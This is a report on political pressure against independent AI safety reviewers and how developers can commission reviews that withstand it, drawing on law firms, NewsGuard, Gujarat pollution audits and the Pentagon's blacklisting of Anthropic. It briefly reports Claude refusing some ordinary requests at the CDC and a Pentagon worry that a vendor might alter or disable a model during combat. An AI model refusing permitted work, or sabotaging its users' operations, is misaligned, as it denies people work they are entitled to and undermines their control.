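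That kind of help would be worth less for an AI review, because readers judge a safety report partly by who wrote it, while a legal argument works just as well whoever drafted it.

#### Firms that Trump never targeted

Most large firms neither sued nor settled. Bloomberg Government's *Big Law Is Standing Down* speculates that some of their leaders decided to avoid cases against the administration after seeing what had happened to other firms. For example, ProPublica quotes a lawsuit in which the American Bar Association said that a firm that had represented it since the 1980s would no longer do so in any case against the administration. The association didn't name the firm, so outsiders cannot check whether the firm had another reason.

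The retreat was far from complete. Within months of settling, Milbank and Skadden joined cases against the administration. ABA Journal's *What pro bono is BigLaw providing under Trump deals?* quotes Bloomberg Law, which found little outward sign nearly five months after the first deals that the agreements had affected firms' business.

There is strong evidence that the orders chilled large law firms, though the size of the effect is uncertain. AI developers would probably react less sharply to what they have seen so far, because the objections to AI reviewers have mostly been remarks, many of them anonymous, rather than presidential orders against named firms.

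### Pressure through a reviewer's customers

NewsGuard, which rates the reliability of news sites, is closer to an AI reviewer than a law firm is. Advertising agencies use its ratings to decide where to place ads. In 2025 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces US competition law, approved a $13.5 billion merger between the agency groups Omnicom and Interpublic. As a condition, the merged company may not withhold advertising from publishers because of their political or ideological viewpoint, unless an individual advertiser expressly asks it to. The FTC (2025) said agencies had been coordinating such decisions, which would be a legitimate antitrust concern if true.

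NewsGuard complained that the order in effect prohibited Omnicom from using its services. The FTC had also demanded NewsGuard's records, and in February 2026 the company sued, accusing the agency of trying to chill its journalism and penalise its clients, according to the U.S. Press Freedom Tracker. The FTC then reached similar settlements with three more advertising groups, changing how NewsGuard's customers could buy advertising, and dropped its demand. MediaPost's *FTC Withdraws Demand For Information From NewsGuard* reports that the agency told the court the settlements had "resolved the issues related to NewsGuard".

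The FTC made a similar demand of Media Matters, a liberal media watchdog. The Cato Institute (2026) says that Media Matters cut back its reporting as a result and that other organisations avoided working with it. These claims warrant some caution because Media Matters made them in its own case against the FTC, and Cato filed a brief supporting the group. Still, a critical AI reviewer would have reason to fear the same two effects.

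### What AI evaluators have reported

There is little direct evidence from AI auditing. Nobody seems to have published a survey asking AI evaluators whether political pressure has changed their work, or asking developers whether it has changed whom they hire. Kalkar and colleagues list when and how evaluators can be swayed as a topic that still needs research. They note that disclosure and recusal can deal with financial conflicts of interest, but political and ideological conflicts are harder to spot and contain.

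Most reports so far concern pressure from the companies. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026) notes that researchers who probe models risk losing access or facing legal threats. In autumn 2026 OpenAI dismissed three employees, two of whom said they believed it was because of how they had communicated with outside evaluators. One of the two, Mikita Balesni, wrote that former colleagues were now afraid to engage with third parties, according to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026). OpenAI disputed the pair's account and said the three had broken its rules on sensitive information. If Balesni is right, this fear could weaken a review without the reviewer knowing, because evaluators rely on staff to tell them where to look.

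After David Sacks questioned METR's independence in September 2026, Anthropic gave it employee-like access and OpenAI signed an agreement with it. This is the best evidence against a strong chilling effect from political pressure, because developers who feared that pressure would have chosen another reviewer.

But September was unusual because a series of incidents with AI agents had made credible outside review much more valuable, and Trump himself had endorsed the idea of external auditors. Both would have pushed developers towards METR whatever Sacks said about it. Outsiders also can't see which reviewers the companies considered and rejected.

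### Can an attack help a critic?

A government attack might improve a reviewer's reputation by suggesting that she says what she thinks. Some lawyers rewarded law firms that resisted Trump by joining them. Seven partners left Willkie Farr & Gallagher, which had settled, for Cooley, which had represented one of the firms that sued. Damian Williams, a former US attorney, left Paul Weiss, which had settled, for Jenner & Block, which fought the order against it and won.

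It is harder to show that resisting helped firms' business. Jenner & Block had double-digit growth in 2025, but its revenue had already risen more than 17% in 2024, before the order, and its leaders credited several years of strategy. Above the Law (2025), a legal news site, compared changes in headcount. Five targeted firms that didn't give in shrank by an average of 2.8%, and the nine that settled shrank by 4.9%. Both groups shrank more than the 100 largest firms overall, which shrank by 1.7%. The groups are also small, and results varied within each. Perkins Coie fought and lost 8% of its lawyers, while Milbank settled and grew by 5%.

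Alex Stamos's group sent the open letter of June 2026 the day before Axios reported the remark about Moussouris, so the letter was not a response to that report, though people who signed later may have had her in mind. The letter shows that many security experts were willing to criticise the administration publicly.

Krebs got more support from individuals than from companies. By the end of April 2025, about two weeks after the large companies declined to comment, experts had published a letter backing him (CyberScoop, 2025). An individual can sign a letter defending someone more easily than a company with government contracts can hire that person. A professor with a secure salary might come out of an attack better known and without losing income, but a consultant would still need a client willing to risk hiring them.

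## How to commission a review that can withstand political attack

A developer can set up a review so that the reviewer is hard to drop and accusations of partisanship are less believable, although it cannot stop officials from making such accusations. Most of this setup has to happen before testing starts, because any rule adopted after a complaint will look like a reaction to it.

### Choosing the reviewer

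The simplest choice is to hire one well-known critic. Her approval would impress people who distrust the company, and she may look for problems that its own staff overlooked. But an official can discredit the whole review by discrediting her. Anthropic was in that position in June 2026, when no other outsider could back up Katie Moussouris's reading of Amazon's report. Forum AI's *How We Pick the Right Experts to Evaluate AI* argues that experts with public reputations are harder to pressure quietly. That is probably true of pressure from a client, but a hostile official can draw on decades of an expert's public statements to attack her.

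A panel whose members have different politics is harder to dismiss. If a former Republican official and a former Democratic one sign the same finding, party loyalty doesn't explain it. *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter from the evaluation organisations in AI Evaluator Forum, asks companies to bring in several evaluators with differing viewpoints and expertise, and to let them report where they disagree. More than 100 people signed it. Panels cost more, though, and members may settle for a vague conclusion that everyone can sign.

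There is also a good argument that choosing reviewers for political balance gives in to political pressure. The developer accepts that party affects findings and has to ask experts about their politics. An official who wants to block someone can complain that the panel leans the wrong way, and what counts as balanced may change after every election. Forum AI warns that aiming for a "perfectly balanced nose count" can get in the way of finding independent thinkers.

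A tester's politics shouldn't affect how often a model completes a simulated attack, so the developer should choose testers for skill. A range of outlooks does help in judging whether that rate is acceptable, so one team could run the tests and a politically mixed panel could then comment on what the results mean. The developer has to appoint the panel before anyone complains. If it adds a Republican because an official objected, it has given in to pressure, and other officials will notice.

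The developer can also publish a list of qualified reviewers and draw one by lot.

### The Gujarat experiment

The best evidence for assigning reviewers by lot comes from pollution audits in India. Since 1996, certain factories in Gujarat have had to hire and pay an auditor every year. Auditors needed relevant degrees and had to recertify every two years, and a firm could audit the same plant for at most three years in a row. Despite these rules, auditors and plants said that a report could cost as little as 10,000 rupees, when a proper audit of a textile plant cost about 40,000 (roughly $850 at the time).

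Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by third-party audits and the response of polluting firms*, tested an alternative with the state's pollution regulator. They took 473 plants in two industrial regions and randomly placed 233 of them in a modified scheme for 2009 and 2010. The other plants went on choosing and paying their own auditors. The modified scheme made these changes:

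- The researchers assigned auditors to plants at random.
- A central pool paid each auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to cover a proper audit.
- Outside technical staff rechecked a random 20% of audit visits, typically about six days later.
- In the second year, pay depended on accuracy, ranging from 35,000 rupees for the least accurate third of auditors to 52,500 for the most accurate.

Under the old system, auditors mostly reported that plants were just within the law. They put 73% of readings for particulates (soot and dust) between 75% and 100% of the legal limit, but only 19% fell in that range when independent teams measured again. In the modified scheme, auditors put 39% of readings in that range, compared with 14% on remeasurement. Their reports were still skewed, but the gap had shrunk from 54 percentage points to about 25. Plants in the scheme were also polluting less when surveyed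 about six months after the last audits. A separate part of the experiment roughly doubled government inspections, from two to four a year, and a preliminary analysis found no significant fall in pollution.

Duflo and colleagues tested the changes together, so their results don't show how much random assignment would have achieved without the pay and the checks. Remeasuring the smoke from a chimney is also easier than repeating a judgement about a company's safety culture. The pressure on these auditors came from clients who wanted a clean report, not from officials who disliked the auditors' politics.

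The experiment is still relevant to political pressure, because an official who wants a softer reviewer usually needs the developer to choose one, and a developer that has given up the choice can't do that.

### What a draw does to the political signal

Suppose a developer's reviewer is drawn at random from a list of ten, three of whom have publicly criticised the president. The developer has a 30% chance of getting a critic whether it wants to annoy the government or please it, so officials can't infer its attitude from the result. If developers choose freely, one that wants to annoy the government is more likely to pick a critic, so officials have some reason to treat the choice as a message.

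Officials who control the list could defeat this by leaving every critic off, and the draw would then make the exclusion look neutral. It is safer for a nonprofit or standards body to keep the list, although officials can pressure those too. California is setting up a registry of AI auditors, according to CNBC (2026), and the EU's AI Office has asked experts what independence and qualifications outside evaluators should have (European Commission, *Call for participants*, 2026). Either effort could help a developer write its criteria, but an official in Washington might distrust a list from California or Brussels as much as a critic.

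A developer that selects its reviewer by random draw is still choosing the reviewer if it can redraw until it likes the result. To prevent this, it should publish the list of candidates and the rules in advance, check for conflicts of interest before the draw, and use a random source that nobody involved controls, such as the winning numbers in a state lottery on a date it has already announced.

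*Frontier AI Auditing* estimated in January 2026 that specialist nonprofits and government institutes had only a few hundred full-time staff working on the safety of frontier models, so the list of reviewers to draw from might have three names on some subjects. Reviewers who fear officials may also decline to join, leaving only uncontroversial ones in the random draw. The developer should therefore publish how many reviewers it invited and how many refused.

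### Disclosing ties and paying the reviewer

The developer should publish each reviewer's ties along with the list of reviewers. An official who raises one of those ties after a critical report will then have to explain why he didn't mention it earlier.

*Frontier AI Auditing* recommends that the lead auditor hold no direct stake in the company, that other team members disclose any they hold, and that pay never depend on the result. It also recommends cooling-off periods for people who move between developers and auditors. Where that would exclude too many experts, a recent employee could do a narrow technical job under someone else's lead. Other professions often consider a firm's independence at risk when one client provides more than 10% or 15% of its fees, but the limit for AI might have to be higher because there are so few frontier developers.

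The AI Evaluator Forum adds that an evaluator should have no other significant business with the company. Accenture, a major customer of Anthropic, seems to fail that test.

The forum also publishes a standard called AEF-1, which sets minimum conditions for independent evaluations. Bak-Coleman (2026) argues in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* that the standard has serious gaps. He says its employment check misses recent jobs, past consulting and pending job offers, and that the standard is too lenient about family and friends and doesn't address donors' undisclosed stakes in AI companies or an evaluator's hope of being invited back. Several of these gaps resemble the complaints about METR, so a developer that relied on AEF-1 alone could face an objection it had never checked for. The developer should ask the reviewer about all of them and about any public statements on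 the model, but it doesn't need to ask how the reviewer votes.

Every way of paying a reviewer has a weakness. A direct fee is simple, but it gives a reviewer who wants more work a reason to be lenient. A reviewer who takes no fee needs donors, and critics can then criticize the donors' investments. *Toward a better evaluations ecosystem* suggests reducing evaluators' dependence on funders by ensuring that no evaluator relies on a single funder or has a company on its board.

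With pooled funding, developers would no longer pay their own reviewers directly. *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* (Koivula and Tlaie, 2025) proposes a fund run by an independent nonprofit, which would choose and pay the assessors and rotate them after a set period. Each leading company might contribute 0.05% of its capital spending on general-purpose AI, or roughly $10 million to $50 million. However, the fund would be a single political target, since an official who could intimidate its managers would influence every review it paid for.

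Insurers are another possibility, because they lose money when a reviewer misses a danger and so have a reason to want accuracy. But *Frontier AI Auditing* found little evidence on how well any of the alternatives work, and it recommended research rather than a particular model.

A developer acting alone can get part of the benefit by paying the whole fee in advance to a third party, which releases it when the reviewer delivers the report, whatever the report concludes.

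### Fixing the scope, the method and the team

Before testing starts, the developer and reviewer should write down the questions, the measurements and what would count as a bad result. Scientists call this pre-registration, and *Frontier AI Auditing* recommends it for audits. A written plan makes it much harder for an official to claim that a critic kept changing the test until the model failed, or for the developer to explain away a failure. If publishing the plan would let someone train the model to pass, an outside body can hold a dated copy until the report is published.

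A plan can also be so narrow that the reviewer misses the real problem. She should be free to choose her methods and investigate unexpected results, as long as the report labels any unplanned tests as such.

The reviewer may need more access during the review. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a workable compromise for a six-week assessment that was due to start in early December 2026. Transluce can ask for more access and OpenAI decides whether to give it, but Transluce will publish what it requested, what OpenAI refused and how the refusals affected its conclusions.

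Under another, riskier term, OpenAI must approve the staff Transluce sends and can screen them for security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest. These are legitimate concerns, but a developer could use the same kind of power to quietly remove someone an official dislikes. A contract should therefore list the only grounds on which the developer can reject someone and require it to give its reason in writing.

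### Publication, redactions and deadlines

The reviewer should control the report's text, so that an official can't suppress the report by pressuring the developer. The developer should only have the right to redact narrow categories of information.

Those categories need careful wording. Transluce has editorial control of its report, but OpenAI can request redactions of intellectual property "and other non-public information", which could cover almost anything embarrassing. Transluce also cannot publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. As a partial safeguard, a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will receive the unredacted findings, so people other than the managers who requested a redaction can see what it removed.

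Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls the right to explain publicly the conditions and limits of Apollo's work an essential part of its agreement with OpenAI. That right is especially useful against political pressure, because a reviewer who can say "the developer removed this section in week six" makes it much harder for the developer to quietly do an official a favour.

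The contract should also set a date after which the reviewer may publish even if the developer hasn't finished commenting. An unfixed security flaw is a good reason to hold back its details for, say, 30 more days, but the contract should forbid the developer to cut or delay anything because an official asked, unless the law requires it. Transluce can take disputes to OpenAI's executives and then to the board committee. An outside arbitrator with a short deadline would be better, since executives worried about a government contract are poor judges of whether to cut a passage that offends the government.

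### Whether the government sees the draft

Officials who see a draft before its release may spot an error, as the US Treasury believed it had in Standard and Poor's 2011 downgrade, or recognise a detail that would help attackers. They are also less likely to feel ambushed when the report is published. But seeing a draft gives them time to put pressure on the developer before the public knows the findings exist.

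The developer could give the government nothing until publication. This limits the opportunity for pressure but is hard to defend when the review covers hacking or biological weapons. Showing the draft to the agency that buys the developer's models is the worst choice, because that agency can most easily threaten the developer's income.

The best compromise is for the reviewer to send the draft to a technical office, such as the Commerce Department's testing centre, after the developer has made its redactions. The office could have ten working days to point out, in writing, any factual errors or dangerous details. The reviewer would decide what to change, then publish the office's comments, without any dangerous details, and a list of her changes. METR did something similar with its paired reviews of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report, and promised another review if the company's final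 text changed in ways that affected METR's opinion.

The reviewer should report urgent flaws at once to whoever can fix them, rather than wait for the draft. No contract can prevent the government from using its legal powers, including the export controls it imposed on Anthropic.

### When an official objects

If an official complains by phone, whoever takes the call should write down what the official said before the end of the day. The developer should then reply in writing, with a copy to the reviewer, to explain how it selected her and ask what exactly is wrong with her competence, ties or method. An official with a real concern can easily answer, but one who objects only to her party affiliation may not want to say so in writing.

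The reply should also offer a second reviewer to work alongside the first. That gives an honest official the check he needs without helping one who wants the findings to disappear. The second reviewer should be the next name in the original draw, because if the official picks the person, critics will say the government wrote the second report.

Sometimes the official's criticism of the reviewer will be right. If the reviewer hid a shareholding, for example, the developer should remove her from the affected work and announce why. The contract should list grounds like this for ending the review early, and require the developer to pay the full fee if it ends the review for any other reason.

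Offering to hire another reviewer when an official complains can backfire. An official can easily keep complaining, while each new reviewer costs the developer money, so the developer should promise only one and refuse to delay publication. Two honest reviewers may also disagree, and an official can then quote whichever one he prefers. The developer's sales staff may want to settle the matter with a friendly call instead of a letter, and the reviewer could then be dropped without anyone having ordered it. Koivula and Tlaie propose a protected channel through which assessors can report attempted interference. They had interference by companies in mind, but reviewers could also use the channel to report officials.

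### An example from list to publication

This example is invented, but the lead reviewer's fee is realistic. *Frontier AI Auditing* roughly estimates that a basic review lasting several weeks to a few months costs $300,000 to $600,000.

A developer plans to release a model on May 10, 2027, and wants to know how well the model can carry out cyberattacks with its safeguards on. The developer pays $700,000 in advance to a nonprofit that will run the review process.

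| Item | Cost |
|---|---|
| Lead reviewer, eight weeks | $420,000 |
| Second reviewer, repeating 8 of the 40 tests at random | $90,000 |
| Nonprofit's fee for keeping the list, running the draw and holding the money | $40,000 |
| Reserve, in case the second reviewer has to repeat the other 32 | $150,000 |
| **Total** | **$700,000** |

The random check covers 20% of the tests, as in Gujarat. If the lead reviewer had made up five of the 40 results, the check would have about a 69% chance of including at least one of them.

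- **January 11:** The nonprofit publishes a list of eight qualified firms, their ties and the rules of the draw. It invites objections until January 22 and receives none.
- **January 25:** The draw puts a firm whose director has campaigned against the president's party first. The next firm drawn becomes the second reviewer.
- **February 5:** The developer and both firms register the 40 tests. If the model succeeds in more than ten, the developer must strengthen its safeguards before release. If the firms' counts differ, the higher one applies.
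- **February 8:** Testing begins.
- **March 10:** An official at an agency that buys the developer's models phones its sales director and says the lead reviewer "works for the other side".
- **March 11:** The developer replies in writing. It explains the draw, asks for any concern about competence, ties or method, and offers to have the second firm repeat every test. Both firms get a copy.
- **March 17:** The official writes back that the lead firm did paid work for a rival developer in 2025. The nonprofit had disclosed this in January, but it is a reasonable concern, so the developer releases the $150,000 reserve. The lead firm carries on.
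- **April 5:** The lead firm delivers its draft, in which the model succeeds in 14 of the 40 tests. The developer has five working days to request redactions.
- **April 12:** The lead firm sends the redacted draft to the government's testing centre, which has until April 23 to comment.
- **April 16:** The second firm, which has no tie to the rival, reports 12 successes.
- **April 30:** Both firms publish, along with the official's letter, the developer's reply and the testing centre's comments.

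Both counts are above ten, so the developer postpones the release and strengthens the safeguards. It would have had to do this even if the second firm had counted only eight, because it had agreed to use the higher count. The agency may still buy from someone else, but the developer has a dated record of what the official said and how it answered him.

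## How a government customer can punish a developer

An agency in a dispute with a developer can usually buy from someone else. It can also take harsher measures that cut the developer off from other agencies or from private companies that work for the government. In early 2026 the Defense Department, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, took several such measures against Anthropic after they disagreed over how the military could use Claude.

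### From a lapsed contract to a ban

Anthropic's *Brief of Petitioner* (2026) lists the ordinary ways of dropping a supplier to argue that the department had no need to call the company a security threat. An agency can decline to award the next contract, end the current one, or negotiate with a contractor to remove a subcontractor. Supply-chain exclusion and debarment are meant for suppliers that the government considers dangerous or dishonest.

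| Measure | Who decides | Legal threshold | Notice and reasons owed | How fast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Not awarding a contract | Contracting officer | A better offer, or a finding that the company is not "responsible" | A losing bidder can usually ask for an explanation; a company that officials never considered gets nothing | At once |
| Not renewing | Contracting officer | Almost none | No reasons | When the current term ends |
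| Ending a contract for convenience | Contracting officer | Ending it is "in the Government's interest" | Written notice, but no proof of fault | On the date in the notice |
| Exclusion from national security systems (10 U.S.C. § 3252) | Defense secretary | Necessary to reduce a supply-chain risk, with no milder measure reasonably available | Notice to Congress, but none in advance to the company | At once |
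| Exclusion under the wider supply-chain law (41 U.S.C. § 4713) | Head of the agency | The same, plus a joint recommendation from the agency's acquisition and information chiefs | Notice, the basis for it and 30 days to reply, which the agency can postpone if the need is urgent | After a month or more, or at once if urgent |
| Barring contractors from using the product | Agency leaders, through contracting officers | One of the exclusion powers, or a change to each contract | Notice to the contractor, not the developer | By a deadline the agency sets |
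| Debarment | The agency's debarring official | A cause listed in the regulations, such as fraud or a serious breach of contract | Written reasons and a chance to respond | Weeks or months, though a temporary suspension can apply at once |
| Informal word to other agencies | Any official | None | None | Within hours |

An agency needs little justification for the mild measures because a customer is normally free to change its mind. If it ends a contract for convenience, it still pays for the work already done. The test of whether a supplier is "responsible" covers its "integrity and business ethics". That phrase is vague enough that an official with a grudge could use it against a company, although the contracting officer has to put a finding against the company in writing.

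Debarment applies across the government and can last for years, but it also comes with the best protection for the company. The official must hear the company's side, and may debar it only to protect the government, not to punish it. An official in a hurry therefore has a reason to avoid the procedure. When agencies refuse to deal with a company without following the debarment procedure, lawyers call it de facto debarment.

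Supply-chain exclusion is much quicker. Congress passed section 3252 after a foreign intelligence service got into classified military networks through malware on a USB drive, according to Lawfare. The section covers the risk that an "adversary" may sabotage or subvert a national security system. Section 4713 comes from a 2018 law passed with the Russian software company Kaspersky and the Chinese manufacturers Huawei and ZTE in mind. A&O Shearman's *DoW and Anthropic showdown continues* calls it the broader of the two. A designation under section 4713 could eventually extend to civilian agencies, according to Gulf Times' *Anthropic has strong case against Pentagon blacklisting*. The government had issued no section 4713 order against Anthropic when the law firm Wiley published *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk “Designation”*.

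Officials are using supply-chain powers more often. In *DeepSeek Order Raises Stakes For AI Supply Chain Diligence* (Howard and Lerman, 2026), two lawyers described new restrictions on the Chinese developer DeepSeek as the latest sign of this.

### Which measures leave a record

The government publishes the names of debarred companies, and contract terminations show up in federal spending data. But a contract that an agency chose not to renew looks much the same in that data as one that ended as planned. If the agency bought Claude through a cloud platform or as part of a contractor's system, Anthropic's name may not appear.

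The defense secretary has to put a supply-chain exclusion in writing, but the company may not learn the reasons because section 3252 lets him restrict their disclosure on national security grounds. Anthropic received notice of its section 4713 designation on March 4, but the letter gave no factual basis. The company first saw the supporting memo on March 19, ten days after it sued.

Informal instructions leave the least evidence. A developer that loses a contract after a private phone call may never learn of the call. Anthropic knew what to challenge because President Trump had publicly told agencies to stop using its products. State Department staff then received instructions "to cancel everything with Anthropic ASAP and strip them out as a sub" (a subcontractor), and the stated reason was "per POTUS". Outsiders can read these messages because the government had to file its records in court.

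An official who wanted to punish a developer for hiring a particular reviewer would probably choose one of the quiet measures, because he would have to justify a formal exclusion by explaining in writing how the choice of reviewer made the product dangerous.

### What a customer cannot normally do

A government customer can refuse to buy a product, but it normally cannot stop others from buying it. A regulator can sometimes block those sales, as the Commerce Department did with its June export controls on Anthropic. Trump's suspension of security clearances at SentinelOne was a third kind of action, since it was neither a purchasing decision nor a regulation of the company's products.

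An agency that bars its contractors from using a product comes close to acting as a regulator. The Pentagon may decide what goes into the systems it pays for, so it can tell a contractor to keep Claude out of a weapons programme. But telling the same contractor to stop using Claude in its accounts department would interfere in private business the Pentagon doesn't pay for. Peter Harrell, a former National Security Council director quoted in *Legal Analysis of the February 27, 2026 Supply Chain Risk Designation*, said the department "can't legally tell contractors don't use Anthropic in private contracts".

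### The two uses Anthropic refused

US intelligence and defence agencies had been using Claude since 2024. Much of what outsiders know about the dispute comes from the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), in which Judge Rita Lin set out the uncontested facts. The department had granted Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting, and in July 2025 gave it a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. Throughout, Anthropic's terms barred the military from using Claude for lethal autonomous warfare or mass surveillance of Americans. However, Anthropic could not see how the military used Claude and had no technical means of enforcing these limits.

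The limits became a problem in autumn 2025, when Anthropic and the department discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, the department's AI platform. The department wanted the right to "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions but kept those two limits. Amodei argued that Claude was not yet reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, where an error could kill soldiers or civilians. On surveillance, he argued that existing law did not account for how much AI could do with information about Americans. He also offered more than once to help the department move to another supplier.

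In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered officials to put an "any lawful use" clause into every AI contract. When he met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, on February 24, he praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities", called Anthropic's concerns understandable, and gave the company until 5 p.m. on February 27 to accept. He threatened to designate it a supply-chain risk if it refused, or possibly to use the Defense Production Act to force it to supply Claude without Anthropic's restrictions. These threats are hard to reconcile, because the first implies that Claude was too dangerous to buy and the second that the military could not do without it.

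Amodei refused publicly on February 26. The next afternoon, Trump posted an order telling every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology immediately, but gave departments that relied on it six months to stop. About an hour later, Hegseth announced on X that he was directing the department to designate Anthropic a supply-chain risk. He added that no contractor, supplier or partner of the military could conduct "any commercial activity" with the company.

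Agencies not involved in the negotiations acted within days. The General Services Administration suspended Anthropic's models on a shared government AI service, the Treasury removed them from its systems, and the agency responsible for nuclear weapons issued stop-work orders. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission rejected a request to authorise Claude.

Hegseth's formal letters reached Anthropic on March 4, one under each law. That morning Emil Michael, the under secretary negotiating for the department, had emailed Amodei, "I think we are very close here". The department then canceled the $200 million agreement, according to Anthropic, and gave its offices and contractors 180 days to remove the company's products. Specialists quoted in Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic at Risk of Huawei-Like Ban After Pentagon Punishment* (2026) said no American company had ever received such a penalty.

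### How contractors reacted, and what it cost

The formal ban was narrower than Hegseth's post. Contractors would have to certify that they did not use Claude in their work for the Pentagon, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *Pentagon formally designates Anthropic as supply-chain risk*, but could apparently still use it for other work. Microsoft kept Anthropic's technology in its products for customers outside defence, Thubron reported in *Anthropic says it will sue Pentagon over supply chain risk label*.

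Lockheed Martin began to distance itself from Anthropic, according to Gamereactor's *Pentagon officially labels Anthropic a supply chain risk "effective immediately"*. More than 100 business customers told Anthropic they had doubts about being associated with it. One partner with a contract worth several million dollars a year switched to a rival's model for a project at the Food and Drug Administration, which has no role in warfare. Trade associations told Lin's court that some of their members had to redesign what they sold to the government, and that nobody had told them what to do about existing products made with Claude's help.

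Anthropic estimated that if every measure stayed in place, it would lose between half and all of its revenue from defence contractors and other clients connected to the department. It put the total loss for 2026 at "multiple billions of dollars". The company made this forecast to persuade a court to step in, so it had an incentive to describe the worst case. The court blocked many of the measures on March 26, less than a month after they took effect. In November, Adevărul's *Conflictul dintre Pentagon și compania care dezvoltă Claude* reported Anthropic's claim that the exclusion had already cost it billions in missed business, but no court has assessed that figure.

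Even a loss of $2 billion would be ten times the value of the cancelled agreement. Most of the feared damage was therefore lost business with other customers, and a developer that counted only its own government contracts would badly underestimate its exposure. In the hypothetical choice between two reviewers, a developer with $2 billion at risk would drop the critic if it thought the chance of a penalty was above 1%.

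The measures did not cripple Anthropic. It listed its shares on the Nasdaq on November 19 and raised $81.3 billion, which Adevărul describes as a record for any listing. A smaller developer might not have had enough private customers to survive the year.

### Why the Pentagon said it could not rely on Anthropic

Michael gave the department's reasons in a four-page memo dated March 2, three days after Hegseth announced the decision. He argued that AI models are easy to manipulate and hard to inspect, so the military has to trust whoever makes them. He warned that a supplier that objected to an operation might alter or disable the model during combat. Michael also wrote that Anthropic wanted to approve operational decisions. He later said that at a meeting in December 2025, the company's leaders had suggested that the military could phone them to request an exception to one of the limits. Anthropic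 denies asking for that role, but if the offer was as Michael described it, a commander would have good reason to refuse it.

The department's supporters also argue that a supplier with its own list of forbidden uses is claiming a power that nobody gave it, because voters choose the president who commands the military and Congress decides what the military may lawfully do. A Pentagon official quoted by Thubron said a vendor could not be allowed to "insert itself into the chain of command". In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling* (Thayer, 2026), the America First Policy Institute, a think tank founded by former Trump officials, accepted that a company may criticise the government and decline its business. It objected that a supplier creates uncertainty in operations when it keeps control over lawful military uses.

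This is a strong argument for buying from someone else, which Anthropic never disputed the department's right to do, but a much weaker argument that Anthropic might sabotage the military. Anthropic gave the court unrebutted evidence that it cannot see, change or switch off the military's copy of a model after delivery. The department and its cloud providers also test each model before using it. The government eventually gave up the claim that Anthropic could manipulate Claude after delivery, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026).

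Michael's argument about training was stronger, because a developer can shape what a model will refuse before handing it over. Claude had refused some requests at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention in 2025. The agency was using the ordinary commercial version, and Anthropic worked with the agency to fix the problem. But any developer could train a model to refuse requests, so the risk doesn't explain why the department singled out Anthropic.

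The military also kept using Claude, reportedly including in strikes on Iran in the days after Trump's order. Important software takes time to replace, which explains some of the delay. Still, a department that truly feared sabotage would have been reluctant to rely on the software in combat.

#### What industry groups and former officials replied

The Information Technology Industry Council, which represents many of the largest technology companies, warned that using emergency supply-chain powers in a contract dispute would create uncertainty and make it harder for the government to buy the best tools. Dean Ball, who had advised the Trump administration on AI, called the broad version of the ban "almost surely illegal". Former heads of the armed services, retired senior officers and former national security officials also filed briefs supporting Anthropic, according to the Civil Rights Litigation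 Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

A Lawfare analysis critical of the ban agreed with the Pentagon that Claude raised real questions about vendor reliability, but found serious legal problems in how Trump and Hegseth responded. Just Security pointed out that both sides had described the breakdown as a disagreement over terms of use, and that neither had blamed it on an adversary.

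#### OpenAI's limits

OpenAI said in July that its contracts with the department bar the use of its technology for mass domestic surveillance or for directing autonomous weapons, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Pentagon Hand Caroline Zier Now Leads OpenAI's Limits on Military Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Outsiders cannot easily compare the two companies' terms, and OpenAI may have given the department the final say over what the limits mean. If the limits are similar, Anthropic's treatment had more to do with how it argued for them, or with politics. Amodei favoured a political explanation, telling staff that the administration disliked Anthropic because it had not donated to Trump.

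### Could hiring a critic have the same result?

Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon began over a restriction on use, not a review. Neither Trump's post nor Hegseth's mentions an outside reviewer, nor do the reasons Lin quotes from Michael's memo. The case shows that the government has these measures and will use them against an American AI company, but it is not evidence that hiring a critic would trigger them.

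Publicity is the closest connection between Anthropic's case and that of a developer who hires critics. Michael wrote that the risk had grown partly because Anthropic behaved in an "increasingly hostile manner through the press", and in August Lin ruled that the government had unlawfully retaliated against the company for its speech. An official who sees public criticism as a security risk might see a critic's published report the same way, especially if the critic had concluded that a model was unfit for some military purpose. But Anthropic had also refused something the department badly wanted. A developer that accepted the department's terms and published a harsh review would give officials much less to object to.

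Some companies may avoid hiring critics without waiting to see whether the government would punish them for it. In *Anthropic Designated a Supply Chain Risk* (2026), the law firm Willkie advised would-be contractors to weigh the risks to their reputation and business before they start negotiating with the administration. A cautious legal department could easily apply the same advice when choosing a reviewer.

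### Relations by December 2026

Different parts of the government continued to treat Anthropic very differently. In April, a month after the designation, senior White House officials were discussing with Amodei how to work together on Mythos. NASA and the NSA, which is part of the Defense Department, had reportedly begun using the model. In early September, Michael reaffirmed the blacklist a day after Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick commented on the company's status. Curi (2026), in *Top Pentagon official reaffirms Anthropic blacklist despite Lutnick comments*, described the administration as not entirely aligned.

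The Pentagon kept moving away from Claude, and in September it expected to shift all its classified AI work to other suppliers by October (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). An appeals court upheld the section 4713 designation that month, as Defense News' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) reported, although Lin had struck down the one under section 3252. In November Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer warned that government contractors relying on Anthropic's models still faced legal risk and disruption.

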